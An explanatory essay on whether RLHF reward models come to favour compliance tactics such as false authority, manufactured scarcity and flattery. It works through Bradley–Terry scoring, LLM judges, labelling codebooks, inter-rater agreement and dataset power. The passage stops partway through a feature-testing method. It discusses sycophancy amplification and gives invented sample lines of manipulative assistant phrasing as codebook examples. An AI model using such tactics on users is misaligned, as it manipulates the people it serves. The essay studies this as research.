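# Do reward models learn to reward authority, scarcity and other compliance tactics?

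## Reward models and the seven principles of influence

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human judgement. People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those picks and gives any new answer a single score. Training then adjusts the assistant to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), an introductory textbook, traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

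For over sixty years, social psychologists have studied what makes people say yes to a request. Robert Cialdini of Arizona State University condensed much of that work into seven principles, including authority, liking and scarcity. People respond to these partly by reflex, and presumably so do the people who compare AI answers. RLHF might therefore reward an assistant for using the same tactics, whether or not anyone intended it.

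### From comparisons to scores

An annotator is a person who compares or rates answers, often someone other than the user who asked the question. Lambert gives a simple example in *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with his book. The annotator sees two answers under the question "Which response is better?" One is just "Paris", and the other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The annotator picks the fuller one. Preference data consist of many such records.

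Many interfaces let annotators rate how strongly they prefer one answer to the other. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used an eight-point scale in its early work, which left no room for a tie. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that developers usually discard these ratings before training and keep only which answer won. He also warns that a "chosen" answer was only judged better than the alternative, and both may have been wrong.

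To turn these records into scores, developers rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden strength, r, and the chance that a judge picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any gap in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 0.5 gives 1 / (1 + 0.607), or 0.62, so A wins 62% of the time, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and it is still used mainly because it worked in early RLHF.

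The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score. Developers train it on each pair to reduce −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is large when the rejected answer has the higher score. Suppose annotators compare a hundred pairs of answers that differ only in that one adds "experts agree", and they choose that version 62 times. Each of those 62 choices widens the gap between the two scores. Each of the other 38 narrows it by a somewhat larger amount, because the model had given the rejected answer the higher score. These effects balance when the gap is about 0.5. The phrase then adds about half a point to the score of answers like these, though the annotators may not have noticed that they preferred it.

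Real data are much messier because, as Lambert's lecture on preferences points out, a single score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's culture and the interface in use. The score alone does not show which of these factors produced it.

### Training towards the score

*AutoRule* (2025), a paper on alternative reward designs, lists the usual three stages of RLHF: fine-tuning on answers that people wrote or annotated, fitting a reward model, and reinforcement learning against its scores. In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more probable. Without a brake, this would drift towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore maximise

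average score − β × drift

where drift (technically the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the model it started as. The constant β sets the price of moving. A high price keeps the assistant close to its starting point, and a low one lets it chase the score.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model without a separate reward model. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model itself, scoring an answer by how much training has raised its probability relative to the starting model. Each recorded choice directly raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Because DPO learns from the same comparisons as a reward model, a bias among annotators can still reach the assistant.

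Much of the feedback now comes from LLM judges, which are language models that grade or compare answers in place of human annotators. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert says that after some early debate, AI feedback "became the default". Cost is a major reason. He estimates that one human preference costs between $1 and $10 or more, and an AI one less than a cent. He also repeats a rule of thumb from the field that human data are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. The leading labs still treat human preference data as an asset that rivals cannot easily copy.

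Judges often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a scheme in which the judge scores an answer on each criterion and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. Lambert's course includes a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some items are easy to check, such as whether the answer names exactly five. Another item gives credit for engaging language that stimulates curiosity, and a rhetorical flourish could plausibly earn points on it.

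The choice of judge also matters. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with five different judges and found that changing only the judge produced a substantial spread in the results. An LLM judge has no money or vanity to appeal to, but it learned from human text, and often from human preferences, so it may have picked up people's biases. It may also have developed others of its own, such as the well-documented tendency of LLM judges to favour their own output.

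### The seven principles

Cialdini's *Influence* describes principles that, in the words of London Business School's *Influence the ultimate business skill*, work "beyond evidence and economic self-interest". A compliance tactic gets agreement through a social or mental shortcut rather than the merits of the case. *The Science of Persuasion*, on Cialdini's site Influence at Work, gives an example from restaurants. Diners who received a mint with the bill tipped around 3% more. When the waiter left one mint, started to walk away, then turned back with an extra one "for you nice people", tips rose by 23%, although the food was the same.

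The same page defines reciprocity, scarcity, authority, consistency and liking in plain terms. *PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well language models follow persuasive dialogues, calls social proof "consensus" and briefly defines it as referring to what other people are doing or have already bought. Unity, which Brodie (2025) explains as favouring members of one's own group, is the newest of the seven principles, so studies that use Cialdini's older list include only six.

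Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to pay for online backup of family photographs. The sentences below are invented examples, one for each principle.

| Principle | What moves people | How an assistant might write it |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | They feel bound to return a favour | "I've drawn up a complete backup plan for you, so do give it a try tonight." |
| Commitment and consistency | They like to act in line with what they have said or done | "You told me these photos matter more than anything else you own, and a backup is how you act on that." |
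| Social proof | They follow what others do | "Most people with a collection like yours have already switched to a paid service." |
| Authority | They follow credible experts | "Leading security researchers recommend a paid service." |
| Liking | They say yes to those they like, including people who praise or resemble them | "What a thoughtful question; you clearly take better care of your files than most." |
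| Scarcity | They want what is rare or about to run out | "This price ends on Friday, so I'd sign up now." |
| Unity | They favour members of their own group | "We parents have to look after these memories." |

Some of these could be good advice. If security researchers do recommend a paid service, the user has learned something useful. In their research review *Social Influence*, Cialdini and Goldstein (2004) link authority and social norms to people's wish to be accurate. They explain that following experts often pays off, and that watching what others do helps most in times of uncertainty. They also report that people readily fall for feigned expertise. An annotator who prefers the answer that mentions experts may therefore be judging well or badly, and the choice alone does not show which. Anyone counting tactics needs labelling rules precise enough to separate an appeal to authority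 from a useful reference.

### The hypothesis and its four links

The hypothesis is that training for approval selects for compliance tactics. For any one tactic, it holds only if four things are true together:

1. Some candidate answers contain the tactic and others do not.
2. Annotators prefer the answers that contain it, and prefer them because of it.
3. The reward model learns that preference.
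4. Training against the reward model makes the tactic more common in the assistant's answers.

Lambert's chapter on preference data explains that developers try to collect comparisons of answers from the family of models they are training, because such data work better. If those models never write "this price ends on Friday", no number of comparisons will show whether annotators like it. Training can also do little to increase a habit that the starting model almost never shows.

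Lambert lists several biases in preference data that pass from annotators into models. These include favouring long answers, giving undue weight to how an answer begins, and rewarding sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising the user where the answer should correct or qualify. He describes sycophancy as reflecting issues within people that developers would not usually think to cover in their instructions to annotators. A preference for expert-sounding prose could pass into models in the same way, but Lambert's list does not show that it does. A preference for manufactured urgency would need its own evidence.

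The reward model can then distort the annotators' choices. It is typically fine-tuned from a language model, and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) warns that it may inherit and amplify signals from that model that are unrelated to people's reasons for choosing. Length is the standard example. *AutoRule* cites an experiment in which rewarding a model only for longer answers gave results comparable to training it with a learned reward model. This complicates any search for compliance tactics, because an answer that cites three experts is also longer, and a high score might have little to do with the experts.

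*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces the full route from annotators to assistant for one behaviour, agreement with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues show that when training pressure is weak, agreement grows if the reward model scores agreeing answers higher, on average, than correcting ones. They also derive the kind of annotator bias that produces this gap. In their experiments such gaps were common, and behaviour shifted in every set-up. The basic result covers any measurable behaviour, so appeals to authority or false deadlines would grow by the same mechanism if they also went with higher reward.

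Amplification can also be large. Best-of-N sampling generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With the half-point bonus for "experts agree", it always keeps the answer with that phrase over an otherwise equal one, although annotators chose such answers only 62% of the time.

Outsiders can rarely trace a preference from the first comparison to the finished product. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, and commercial labs publish even less. He calls the link from data to behaviour "largely unaudited". Researchers therefore tend to test one step at a time, using public datasets and reward models, and a finding about one step doesn't settle the others.

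### A request or a verdict

The main reason for doubt is what annotators do. Cialdini and Goldstein define compliance as acquiescence to a request. The request may be implicit, as in a political advertisement that praises a candidate without mentioning the vote, but the target always recognises that someone is urging a particular response. The sample dialogue from Yu and colleagues fits this definition. Bob wants Alice to come on a botanical garden tour, but she would rather go shopping. He tells her that the flowers are rare, then that the guides are experts, and he succeeds if she comes along.

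The annotator judges which of two answers is better, usually to somebody else's question, and isn't asked to comply with any request. A scarcity line such as "This price ends on Friday" gives the annotator little reason to prefer an answer, because the annotator has no photographs at stake and no discount to lose. The line may even count against the answer if it seems pushy or false. Reciprocity and commitment are weakened in the same way, because a favour to the user doesn't put the annotator in debt, and the annotator never said that the photographs mattered. For these tactics, decades of field experiments on tips, billboards and sales are weak evidence about how annotators choose between answers.

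Authority and liking probably carry over better to the new setting. A reader who has to judge an answer on an unfamiliar subject will take signs of expertise as signs that the answer is right, and only has to read it for this to happen. Warmth can make an answer more pleasant to anyone, including a bystander. Social proof could also be taken as evidence, while unity would depend on whether the annotator belongs to the group the answer appeals to.

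The annotator is sometimes also the user. In Anthropic's early interface, the annotator held the conversation and then chose between two replies. Commercial assistants also collect thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side choices from ordinary users. Lambert, crediting OpenAI co-founder John Schulman with the question, asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. When one person does both, praise and favours in a reply are directed at the person rating it and can win a better rating. Urgency benefits less because users usually give a thumbs-up within moments of reading, before they have paid for the backup or let Friday pass.

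## Defining the tactics so that they can be counted

Suppose an assistant tells the owner of the family photographs, "According to one large storage firm, about one drive in seventy fails each year, so keep a second copy." Anyone counting compliance tactics has to decide whether this sentence is one. Citing a storage firm looks like an appeal to authority, but the sentence also gives a figure and a reason, as good advice should. Psychologists, marketers and computer scientists have all published lists of persuasive techniques, and the sentence is clearly persuasion by some of those lists but barely qualifies by others. The choice of list can therefore make the count of tactics high or low for the same set of answers.

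### Techniques people use on each other

In 1967 the sociologists Gerald Marwell and David Schmitt listed 16 ways of getting somebody to do something. Boster (1977) reprints their definitions and reanalyses their data in *An Empathy Model of Compliance-Gaining Message Selection*. Some techniques, such as promises, threats and "aversive stimulation" (punishing people until they give in), need power over the other person. Others need a shared history, as when the persuader calls in an old favour ("debt"). A few work on self-image, as when the persuader suggests that a person with good qualities would comply ("positive altercasting").

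Much of this list doesn't apply to an AI assistant, which can't punish anyone and is rarely owed a favour. Two of the techniques, however, closely fit the advice an assistant gives. "Positive expertise" means telling people that good things will follow if they comply, because of how the world works, and "negative expertise" means telling them that bad things will follow if they don't. Boster's example is a father who tells his son that studying now will lead to college and an exciting job. Despite the name, neither technique requires an expert. The warning about failing drives is negative expertise, and so is much honest advice that comes with a reason.

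Marwell and Schmitt wrote one message for each technique in each of four situations, 64 in all, and asked 608 undergraduates which ones they would use. Their study therefore measures what people are willing to say, which may differ from what works. Boster also found that the categories overlap. "Your friends would be proud of you if you did well in math" belongs under "positive esteem", but it promises a good consequence, so it could equally go under "positive expertise". However, three later studies had used the list to write messages for eleven new situations, and had produced a suitable message for every technique each time. Writing an example to fit a label is evidently easy, but a tester of preference data has the harder task of labelling thousands of sentences that somebody else wrote.

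Researchers kept publishing new lists. In 1994 Kathy Kellermann and Tim Cole gathered more than 820 strategies from the academic literature and merged them into 64, in an article subtitled "Taxonomic disorder and strategic confusion". Part of the trouble is that researchers use the same word for different tactics. For Marwell and Schmitt, "liking" means being friendly to put somebody in a good mood before asking. Cialdini also uses it for physical attractiveness and similarity.

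### Reasons for saying yes

Cialdini arrived at a much shorter list by spending time among salespeople, fundraisers and marketers and studying the methods they taught one another. He grouped these methods by why people respond to them. His principles leave out plain argument, so a reason such as "drives fail" doesn't count by itself. They therefore fit a hypothesis about shortcuts better than the 1967 list does.

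These principles are still awkward as labels, because each one explains a person's behaviour, and one sentence can trigger several. "Most parents at your school have switched" appeals both to the number of parents who have switched and to a shared identity. Labellers therefore need to judge each principle separately so that they can mark more than one.

Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) counted the six older principles this way in *Mind What You Ask For*. Four judges read 517 answers in which language models had tried to change someone's mind on topics such as the death penalty, and a principle counted as present if at least three judges saw it. Social proof appeared in 59% of the answers, authority in 45.6%, commitment in 41.8%, liking in 27.1%, scarcity in 8.3% and reciprocity in 1.9%, or about ten answers. Reciprocity was this rare even though the models were explicitly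 told to persuade, so a tester who wants to study it in ordinary answers will probably need a very large sample.

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo divided persuasion differently in their Elaboration Likelihood Model. A reader on the central route weighs the evidence and arguments, while a reader on the peripheral route goes by cues such as the source's credibility or the emotional tone. People tend to take the central route when they care about the question, know enough to judge it and aren't distracted.

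Compliance tactics can't be defined as everything that persuades by the peripheral route, because the route depends on the reader as well as the text. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which less involved readers treat the number of supporting points as a sign of strength. Five reasons for buying a backup service could persuade one annotator on their merits and another by their number, even though both read the same text.

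The model also suggests that some tactics could work better on annotators because they have little at stake. They have less reason to read closely, so they should rely more on cues. An expert's name or a long list of reasons could then persuade a paid annotator more than the worried owner of the photographs. Gong and colleagues note that the effect of a credible source varies with the reader's involvement. A deadline on somebody else's discount, though, seems likely to have less effect on annotators.

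### Codebooks for text

More recent lists come with instructions for labelling text. Shi, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Lumen*, trained nine students to mark Cialdini's six principles, along with features such as emphasis and blame, in phishing emails, Russian propaganda advertisements and news articles. Their definition of authority covers officials, experts and any reputable organisation, and the examples in their codebook include "According to data from Mapping Police Violence" and "Autopsy says".

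Using that definition, the students found authority in 71% of the texts. The figure was 92% for fake news and 88% for mainstream news, but only 45% for phishing emails. Journalists routinely attribute their claims, and fake news copies the habit, so the label mostly reflected a convention of news writing. The codebook also gives "According to data from Mapping Police Violence" as an example of objectivity, and nearly half the texts carried both labels. An assistant that cites its sources carefully would score very high on this measure of authority.

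Gong and colleagues count far more things as persuasion. Their index has 15 dimensions, sorted under Aristotle's three headings of reason, character and emotion. The five under reason include evidence, specificity and the acknowledgement of opposing views. Reciprocity and scarcity have their own dimensions, but social proof and liking don't. They state that a score describes the rhetoric and doesn't show whether a claim is true or an argument valid. This index suits a study of public-health messages, but in a test of reward models it would make training an assistant to give better reasons look the same as training it to manipulate.

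*Persuasion Strategies in Advertisements* (Kumar, Jha and colleagues, 2022) defines 20 strategies for labelling image advertisements. The most common one in its data was "concreteness", the use of facts, evidence and statistics. Zeng and colleagues' 2024 list of 40 techniques includes "logical appeal" and "evidence-based persuasion" alongside social proof and time pressure. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) used that list to audit everyday chatbot conversations and found at least one technique in virtually every reply. One of its examples of a logical appeal simply explains how nicotine patches reduce cravings.

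The table applies the definitions in each list to the invented sentence about failing drives.

| List | Purpose | Label for the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Marwell and Schmitt's 16 techniques | Everyday requests between people | Negative expertise |
| Cialdini's seven principles | Sales, fundraising and other requests | Authority if the firm's name stands in for a reason, otherwise none |
| Shi and colleagues | Phishing, propaganda and news | Authority and objectivity |
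| Kumar and colleagues | Image advertisements | Concreteness, perhaps trustworthiness |
| Gong and colleagues | Argumentative writing | Evidence, and logic and cohesion |
| Zeng and colleagues' 40 techniques | Labelling persuasive messages | Evidence-based persuasion, perhaps logical appeal |

Cialdini's list is the only one here that might exclude the sentence. His principles are the natural starting point because the hypothesis concerns shortcuts, but a tester should also record evidence and argument as separate, neutral features. Answers that name experts often give more reasons too, so without a separate label for reasons, a tester couldn't tell whether annotators liked the mention of experts or the reasons.

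Two studies could report opposite results for "commitment" and both be right, because researchers use the word for different things. Cialdini uses it for what the target has already said or done, while the index by Gong and colleagues measures the speaker's resolve and investment. Shi and colleagues count any call to action as commitment, even "buy now", which another tester might count as scarcity.

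### How well the tactics work on people

If a tactic hardly moves people in ordinary life, there is less reason to expect it to move annotators. Some of the best-known experiments on compliance use two requests in a row. In the foot-in-the-door technique, the first request is small. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Compliance* describes a 2003 experiment by Burger and Caldwell in which some participants first signed a petition about homelessness. When the researchers then asked them to spend a Saturday afternoon sorting food donations, 51% agreed, compared with 32% of those who had received no earlier request. The odds of agreement roughly doubled, though this is one experiment and other requests could give quite different figures.

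The door-in-the-face technique reverses the order. The persuader opens with a request so large that most people refuse, then retreats to the smaller one they wanted all along. Cialdini and colleagues published the classic demonstration in 1975, and Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) directly replicated it in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*. FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists the result as a success, with compliance rates about as high as those 45 years earlier. SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time* adds that further analyses tied the effect to the norm of reciprocity, in which people feel bound to make a concession because the asker has made one. It also cautions that this is only one replication of one finding.

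Macmillan's *Four Compliance Techniques* lists two more of these sequences. In low-balling, someone agrees to an attractive offer, which then gets worse. In the that's-not-all technique, the offer gets better before the person has replied. An assistant could fit that's-not-all into one answer, but the other three sequences need the user to respond partway through, so a dataset that compares single answers to single questions can't contain them. A dataset of multi-turn conversations might, if someone labels each conversation as a whole.

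For scarcity, the classic evidence comes from biscuits. Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975), in *Effects of supply and demand on ratings of object value*, had 200 students rate cookies that were either scarce or plentiful, and the students found the scarce ones more desirable. Later attempts to replicate scarcity research have gone less well, but the best-known failures tested other outcomes:

- FORRT's *The Dark Side of Scarcity Promotions* records a failure to reproduce the finding that limited-quantity promotions make people aggressive. The aggression measure was 0.33 after a scarcity promotion and 0.32 without one.
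- FORRT's *Scarcity Polarizes Preferences* records a failed test of whether scarcity changes the variety people choose. Participants picked 2.92 different vegetables on average when supplies were scarce and 2.86 when they were abundant.

Both replications come from a project that repeated 20 scarcity studies. In *Replicating scarcity*, Collins welcomes the project and discusses one of the original papers. That paper is about people who are short of resources, which has little to do with sales deadlines such as "offer ends Friday". The failed replications are a good reason to distrust broad claims about scarcity, but they don't show whether a deadline makes people want what is on offer.

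One popular explanation for consistency is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against their beliefs. In the standard induced-compliance experiment, participants write an essay against their own opinion and researchers check whether the opinion shifts towards the essay. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* (2024) concludes that its results call into question whether this method gives robust evidence for dissonance. This makes one explanation of why foot-in-the-door works look weaker, but the tactic could still work, since studies of it measure whether people agree to a request, not whether they change their minds.

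Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, give some further support. Gong and colleagues cite several in explaining their dimensions. Telling people that they are free to refuse makes them more likely to agree. One-sided messages persuade less well than messages that raise an objection and rebut it, but better than messages that raise an objection and don't rebut it. Credible sources generally help too. This evidence doesn't provide a common scale for ranking Cialdini's principles, because the outcomes range from hours volunteered to ratings of cookies.

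Social psychology has a poor record when many laboratories repeat the same study. Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, look for explanations other than the original research being wrong. Participants in these projects are often barely engaged, and the few procedures in which people really interact have done much better than the rest. An annotator working alone through a queue of answers is more like a disengaged participant than a shopper facing a salesperson.

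Door-in-the-face has the most reassuring replication of these tactics, but it is among the hardest to carry over to preference data because it requires one person who has just refused a request and another who has visibly backed down. Foot-in-the-door requires an earlier agreement by the same person. Source credibility requires no such history, so the evidence about it is a better guide to annotators' choices than the more dramatic effects from face-to-face requests.

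### A codebook for AI answers

The codebook below adapts the seven principles to an assistant's answers. All the examples are invented and use the earlier question about backing up photographs.

| Principle | Counts | Does not count | Example that counts | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert, institution or credential stands in for a reason | An accurate citation that supports the claim and that a reader can check | "Experts agree that paid storage is the only sensible choice." | "The provider's terms, section 4, say it deletes files after a year without a login." |
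| Social proof | Popularity serves as a reason to act | Accurate information about other people that the user asked for | "Everyone is moving to the cloud these days." | "You asked what others use. In this survey, most people kept a second drive." |
| Scarcity | An invented, exaggerated or irrelevant limit adds pressure | A real deadline that affects the decision | "Act today, before it's too late for your memories." | "Your old account closes on 31 March, so download the files before then." |
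| Liking | Praise, warmth or claimed similarity that the user's message does not warrant | Deserved, specific praise, and ordinary politeness | "You clearly have a brilliant mind for this." | "Sorting the folders by year was useful, because it makes them easier to restore." |
| Reciprocity | A reminder of help or a concession comes with a request | Help with no request attached | "I put a lot of work into this plan, so please follow it." | "Here is a plan for 40 gigabytes of photographs." |
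| Commitment and consistency | The user's earlier words or actions become pressure to agree | Recalling a goal or limit in order to fit the advice to it | "You promised yourself you'd fix this, so you can't back out now." | "You said your budget was £50, so I left out the dearer plans." |
| Unity | A shared identity serves as a reason | A fact about the user's group that bears on the question | "Those of us with children don't take risks like this." | "As a student, you qualify for the lower price." |

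Many of these distinctions depend on facts outside the answer. A labeller who reads "your account closes on 31 March" can see a deadline but not whether it is real. Shi and colleagues told their coders not to check facts, which made labelling faster but put real and invented deadlines in the same category. A better procedure is for the labeller to mark every appeal to authority, scarcity and so on, then record separately whether it is warranted, unwarranted or impossible to judge. Only unwarranted appeals are compliance tactics in the strict sense, but the count of all appeals is also worth keeping, because if annotators reward every deadline, real or not, the reward model may learn to do the same.

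An experiment on misinformation gives another reason to keep the steps apart. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught language models about common persuasion strategies and then had them rate how believable claims were, from 1 to 7. After this briefing, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its average rating of *true* claims from 5.26 to 4.82, but its ratings of false claims didn't fall. When the briefing also included a reminder that a persuasion strategy doesn't make a claim false, the model's ratings of true claims rose and those of false claims fell. In a similar experiment with 749 people, ratings of true claims were almost identical under every briefing. The risk of confusing persuasion with falsehood is therefore greater when a tester uses a language model for the labelling, and the model's instructions may need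 to include the reminder.

Authority is easily confused with assertiveness, meaning how confidently an answer is worded. Gong and colleagues score hedges and hesitations as lowering authority and credibility, so on their measure an answer can gain authority just by dropping "perhaps", without mentioning an expert. A tester who wants to know whether annotators reward expertise or confidence should label the two separately.

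Appeals to authority also differ in whose authority they invoke. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) studies how people's phrasing sways models. It separates an endorsement ("This request has executive sponsorship") from a claim to personal status ("As your system administrator"). In an assistant's answer, the matching distinction is between citing a doctor and writing as if the assistant were one.

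Labellers should be able to mark as many tactics as they find. Poungpeth and colleagues allowed at most three techniques per reply, and Kumar and colleagues allowed at most three per advertisement. With such a cap, a brief "sign up today" can go unlabelled in a reply full of arguments and encouragement. Guo and colleagues point out that a cap can also make strategies seem to occur together less often than they do, because they compete for a limited number of labels.

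Length causes a similar distortion, because a long answer has more room for a tactic to appear at least once. Gong and colleagues deal with this by scoring density. Most of their features use

score = 1 − e^(−0.5r)

where r is the number of matching phrases per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). One urgent phrase in a 50-token answer gives r = 2 and a score of 0.63. The same phrase in a 400-token answer gives r = 0.25 and a score of only 0.12. That corrects for length but may correct too far, since an annotator might well react to a single mention of Harvard wherever it appears. It is safer to record both whether a tactic appears and how long the answer is, and to compare answers of similar length.

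### Agreement between labellers

A codebook is only useful if different people apply it in the same way. The simplest check is to have two labellers work through the same answers and count how often they agree. For rare tactics this figure is misleading, because two people who almost never mark anything will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

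κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if each labeller placed the same number of marks at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two labellers look for scarcity in 100 answers and each marks eight. Four of those answers are the same, and each labeller also marks four that the other doesn't, which leaves 88 that neither marks. They agree on 92 of the 100 answers, so p_o = 0.92. By chance, both would say yes 0.08 × 0.08 of the time and both would say no 0.92 × 0.92 of the time, so p_e = 0.853. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.46.

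Now suppose the labellers look for authority, and each marks 50 answers, 46 of which the other also marks. Agreement is again 92%, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa is 0.84. The labellers disagreed about eight answers in both cases, but for scarcity those eight were two thirds of the answers either labeller had marked.

This explains why published figures can look inconsistent. Shi and colleagues report raw agreement of 66% to 99% across their categories, with kappas from 0.40 to 0.90. They consider kappa too conservative and add a more lenient index, which ranges from 0.67 to 0.99. Their objection is fair when a category is very rare, because one or two disputed texts can change kappa a lot. But a lenient index can be high even when labellers rarely agree on which texts contain the tactic. For scarcity or reciprocity, a tester should also report the counts, such as "four marked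 by both, eight by only one".

Averages over many labels can hide the same thing. In the study by Poungpeth and colleagues, two annotators labelled a trial set of 53 chatbot replies. Their kappa was 0.847 when all their decisions were pooled, but only 0.597 when every technique had equal weight. The lower figure suggests that they agreed less on the rarer techniques, some of which may have appeared only once or twice. A study of Cialdini's principles therefore needs a separate kappa for each principle as well as any pooled figure.

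Kumar and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.55 for their advertisements, but add that the highest possible value was 0.76. Kappa can't reach 1 when labellers use a category at different rates. If one labeller marks 20 answers out of 100 and the other marks ten, they must disagree on at least ten, and kappa can't exceed about 0.62. Kumar and colleagues divide 0.55 by 0.76 and describe the result, 0.72, as substantial agreement. That seems generous, because someone who marks twice as many answers as a colleague probably has a looser idea of what counts, and a codebook should remove that kind of disagreement.

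Rules for settling disagreements between judges also change the totals. Suppose each judge spots a genuine appeal to authority 70% of the time, independently of the others. If at least three of four judges must spot it, as in the study by Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 65% of genuine appeals will count. If only one of two judges must spot it, 91% will. Percentages from studies with different rules therefore can't be compared directly, even when the studies all use Cialdini's definitions.

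Noisy labels also make a real preference look smaller. Suppose annotators choose answers with a false deadline 60% of the time against otherwise similar answers, but half the answers labelled "scarcity" have no false deadline and win only 50% of the time. The measured preference would be 55%, which could easily be mistaken for no preference in a small sample. Biased labels are worse because they can make a preference appear where none exists. If labellers are more likely to mark "authority" in answers that are accurate and well written, authority will seem to win comparisons even when annotators are choosing on accuracy alone.

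## Checking which preferences a dataset can reveal

A dataset can show whether annotators prefer answers that mention a deadline only if some answers mention one and others don't. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) defines a measurable preference as a feature on which the answers in a dataset differ, and an expressed preference as a feature that predicts which answer annotators chose. Its example is an emphasis on secular or traditional values. If the two answers in every pair emphasize the same values, the dataset can't show which values annotators prefer.

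The Bradley–Terry formula explains why. Suppose a tactic adds b points to the score of any answer that contains it. If only answer A contains the tactic, the chance that an annotator picks A is σ(r_A + b − r_B), so each choice carries some information about b. If both answers contain it, the chance is

σ((r_A + b) − (r_B + b)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

and b drops out. A tactic that appears in every answer is therefore as hard to learn about as one that appears in none.

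Other differences between the answers also matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, a model may learn crude preferences about refusals or formatting but nothing subtle about truthfulness. Similarly, if false deadlines appeared only in badly written answers, those answers would lose most of their comparisons even if annotators had no objection to the deadlines.

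### How many informative pairs a tester needs

Only pairs in which exactly one answer contains the tactic are informative. If each answer contains it with probability p, independently of the other, the share of informative pairs is 2p(1 − p). This share peaks at 50% when half of all answers contain the tactic, and is only about 2% when p is 1% or 99%. At the rates that Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues found in deliberately persuasive answers, about 15% of pairs would be informative for scarcity and about 4% for reciprocity. The shares are probably much lower for ordinary answers. Two answers from the same model to the same question also tend to be similar, which lowers the shares further.

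The tactic's win rate, w, is the share of informative pairs in which annotators chose the answer that contains it. With n informative pairs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(w(1 − w) / n)

The table gives the margin for a dataset of 100,000 pairs and a win rate near 50%.

| Share of pairs the tactic separates | Informative pairs | 95% margin on the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.8 points |
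| 1% | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 5% | 5,000 | 1.4 points |
| 20% | 20,000 | 0.7 points |

With 100 informative pairs, a win rate of 55% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 45% to 65%, so annotators might mildly dislike the tactic or like it a lot. With 20,000 informative pairs, the same 55% would clearly show a preference for the tactic. Reducing the margin of error to two points takes about 2,400 informative pairs. If the responses differ in whether they use the tactic in only one pair in a thousand, that would require about 2.4 million comparisons.

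A reward model learns from the same 100 pairs and must also separate the tactic from everything else that differs between the answers, so it can hardly learn a preference for the tactic from them. It could still end up with one, because it starts out as a language model with its own associations, and it may extend what it learned about pushy answers to deadlines. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes such scores, far from the labelled examples, as learned rather than observed. Without informative pairs, the tester therefore can't tell from the dataset whether the annotators or the reward model prefer the tactic.

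How developers generate a dataset's answers affects which preferences it can reveal. Movva and colleagues compare two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators were given the same instructions to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, at a setting that makes the wording more random. They differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers to each prompt and was instructed to make their values diverse. These answers are similar in style but differ in substance, for example in whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

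Before paying any annotators, a tester can check whether the answers in each pair differ in their use of a compliance tactic. If hardly any pairs differ in appeals to authority, the tester can ask a model to write some answers with an appeal and some without, then check that the new pairs differ.

### Testing a list of features

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used an early method that starts from a list of features. Their data came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset whose first two letters stand for "helpful" and "harmless". They took 15,000 random pairs from the part about helpfulness. The models they used are long out of date, but the steps are easy to follow and to repeat:

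1. They asked Claude 2, an Anthropic model, to suggest features that might matter, then grouped similar suggestions and selected 24.
2. For each pair and each feature, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 which answer had more of it, with a tie as a third option. This gives φ = +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B does and 0 for a tie.
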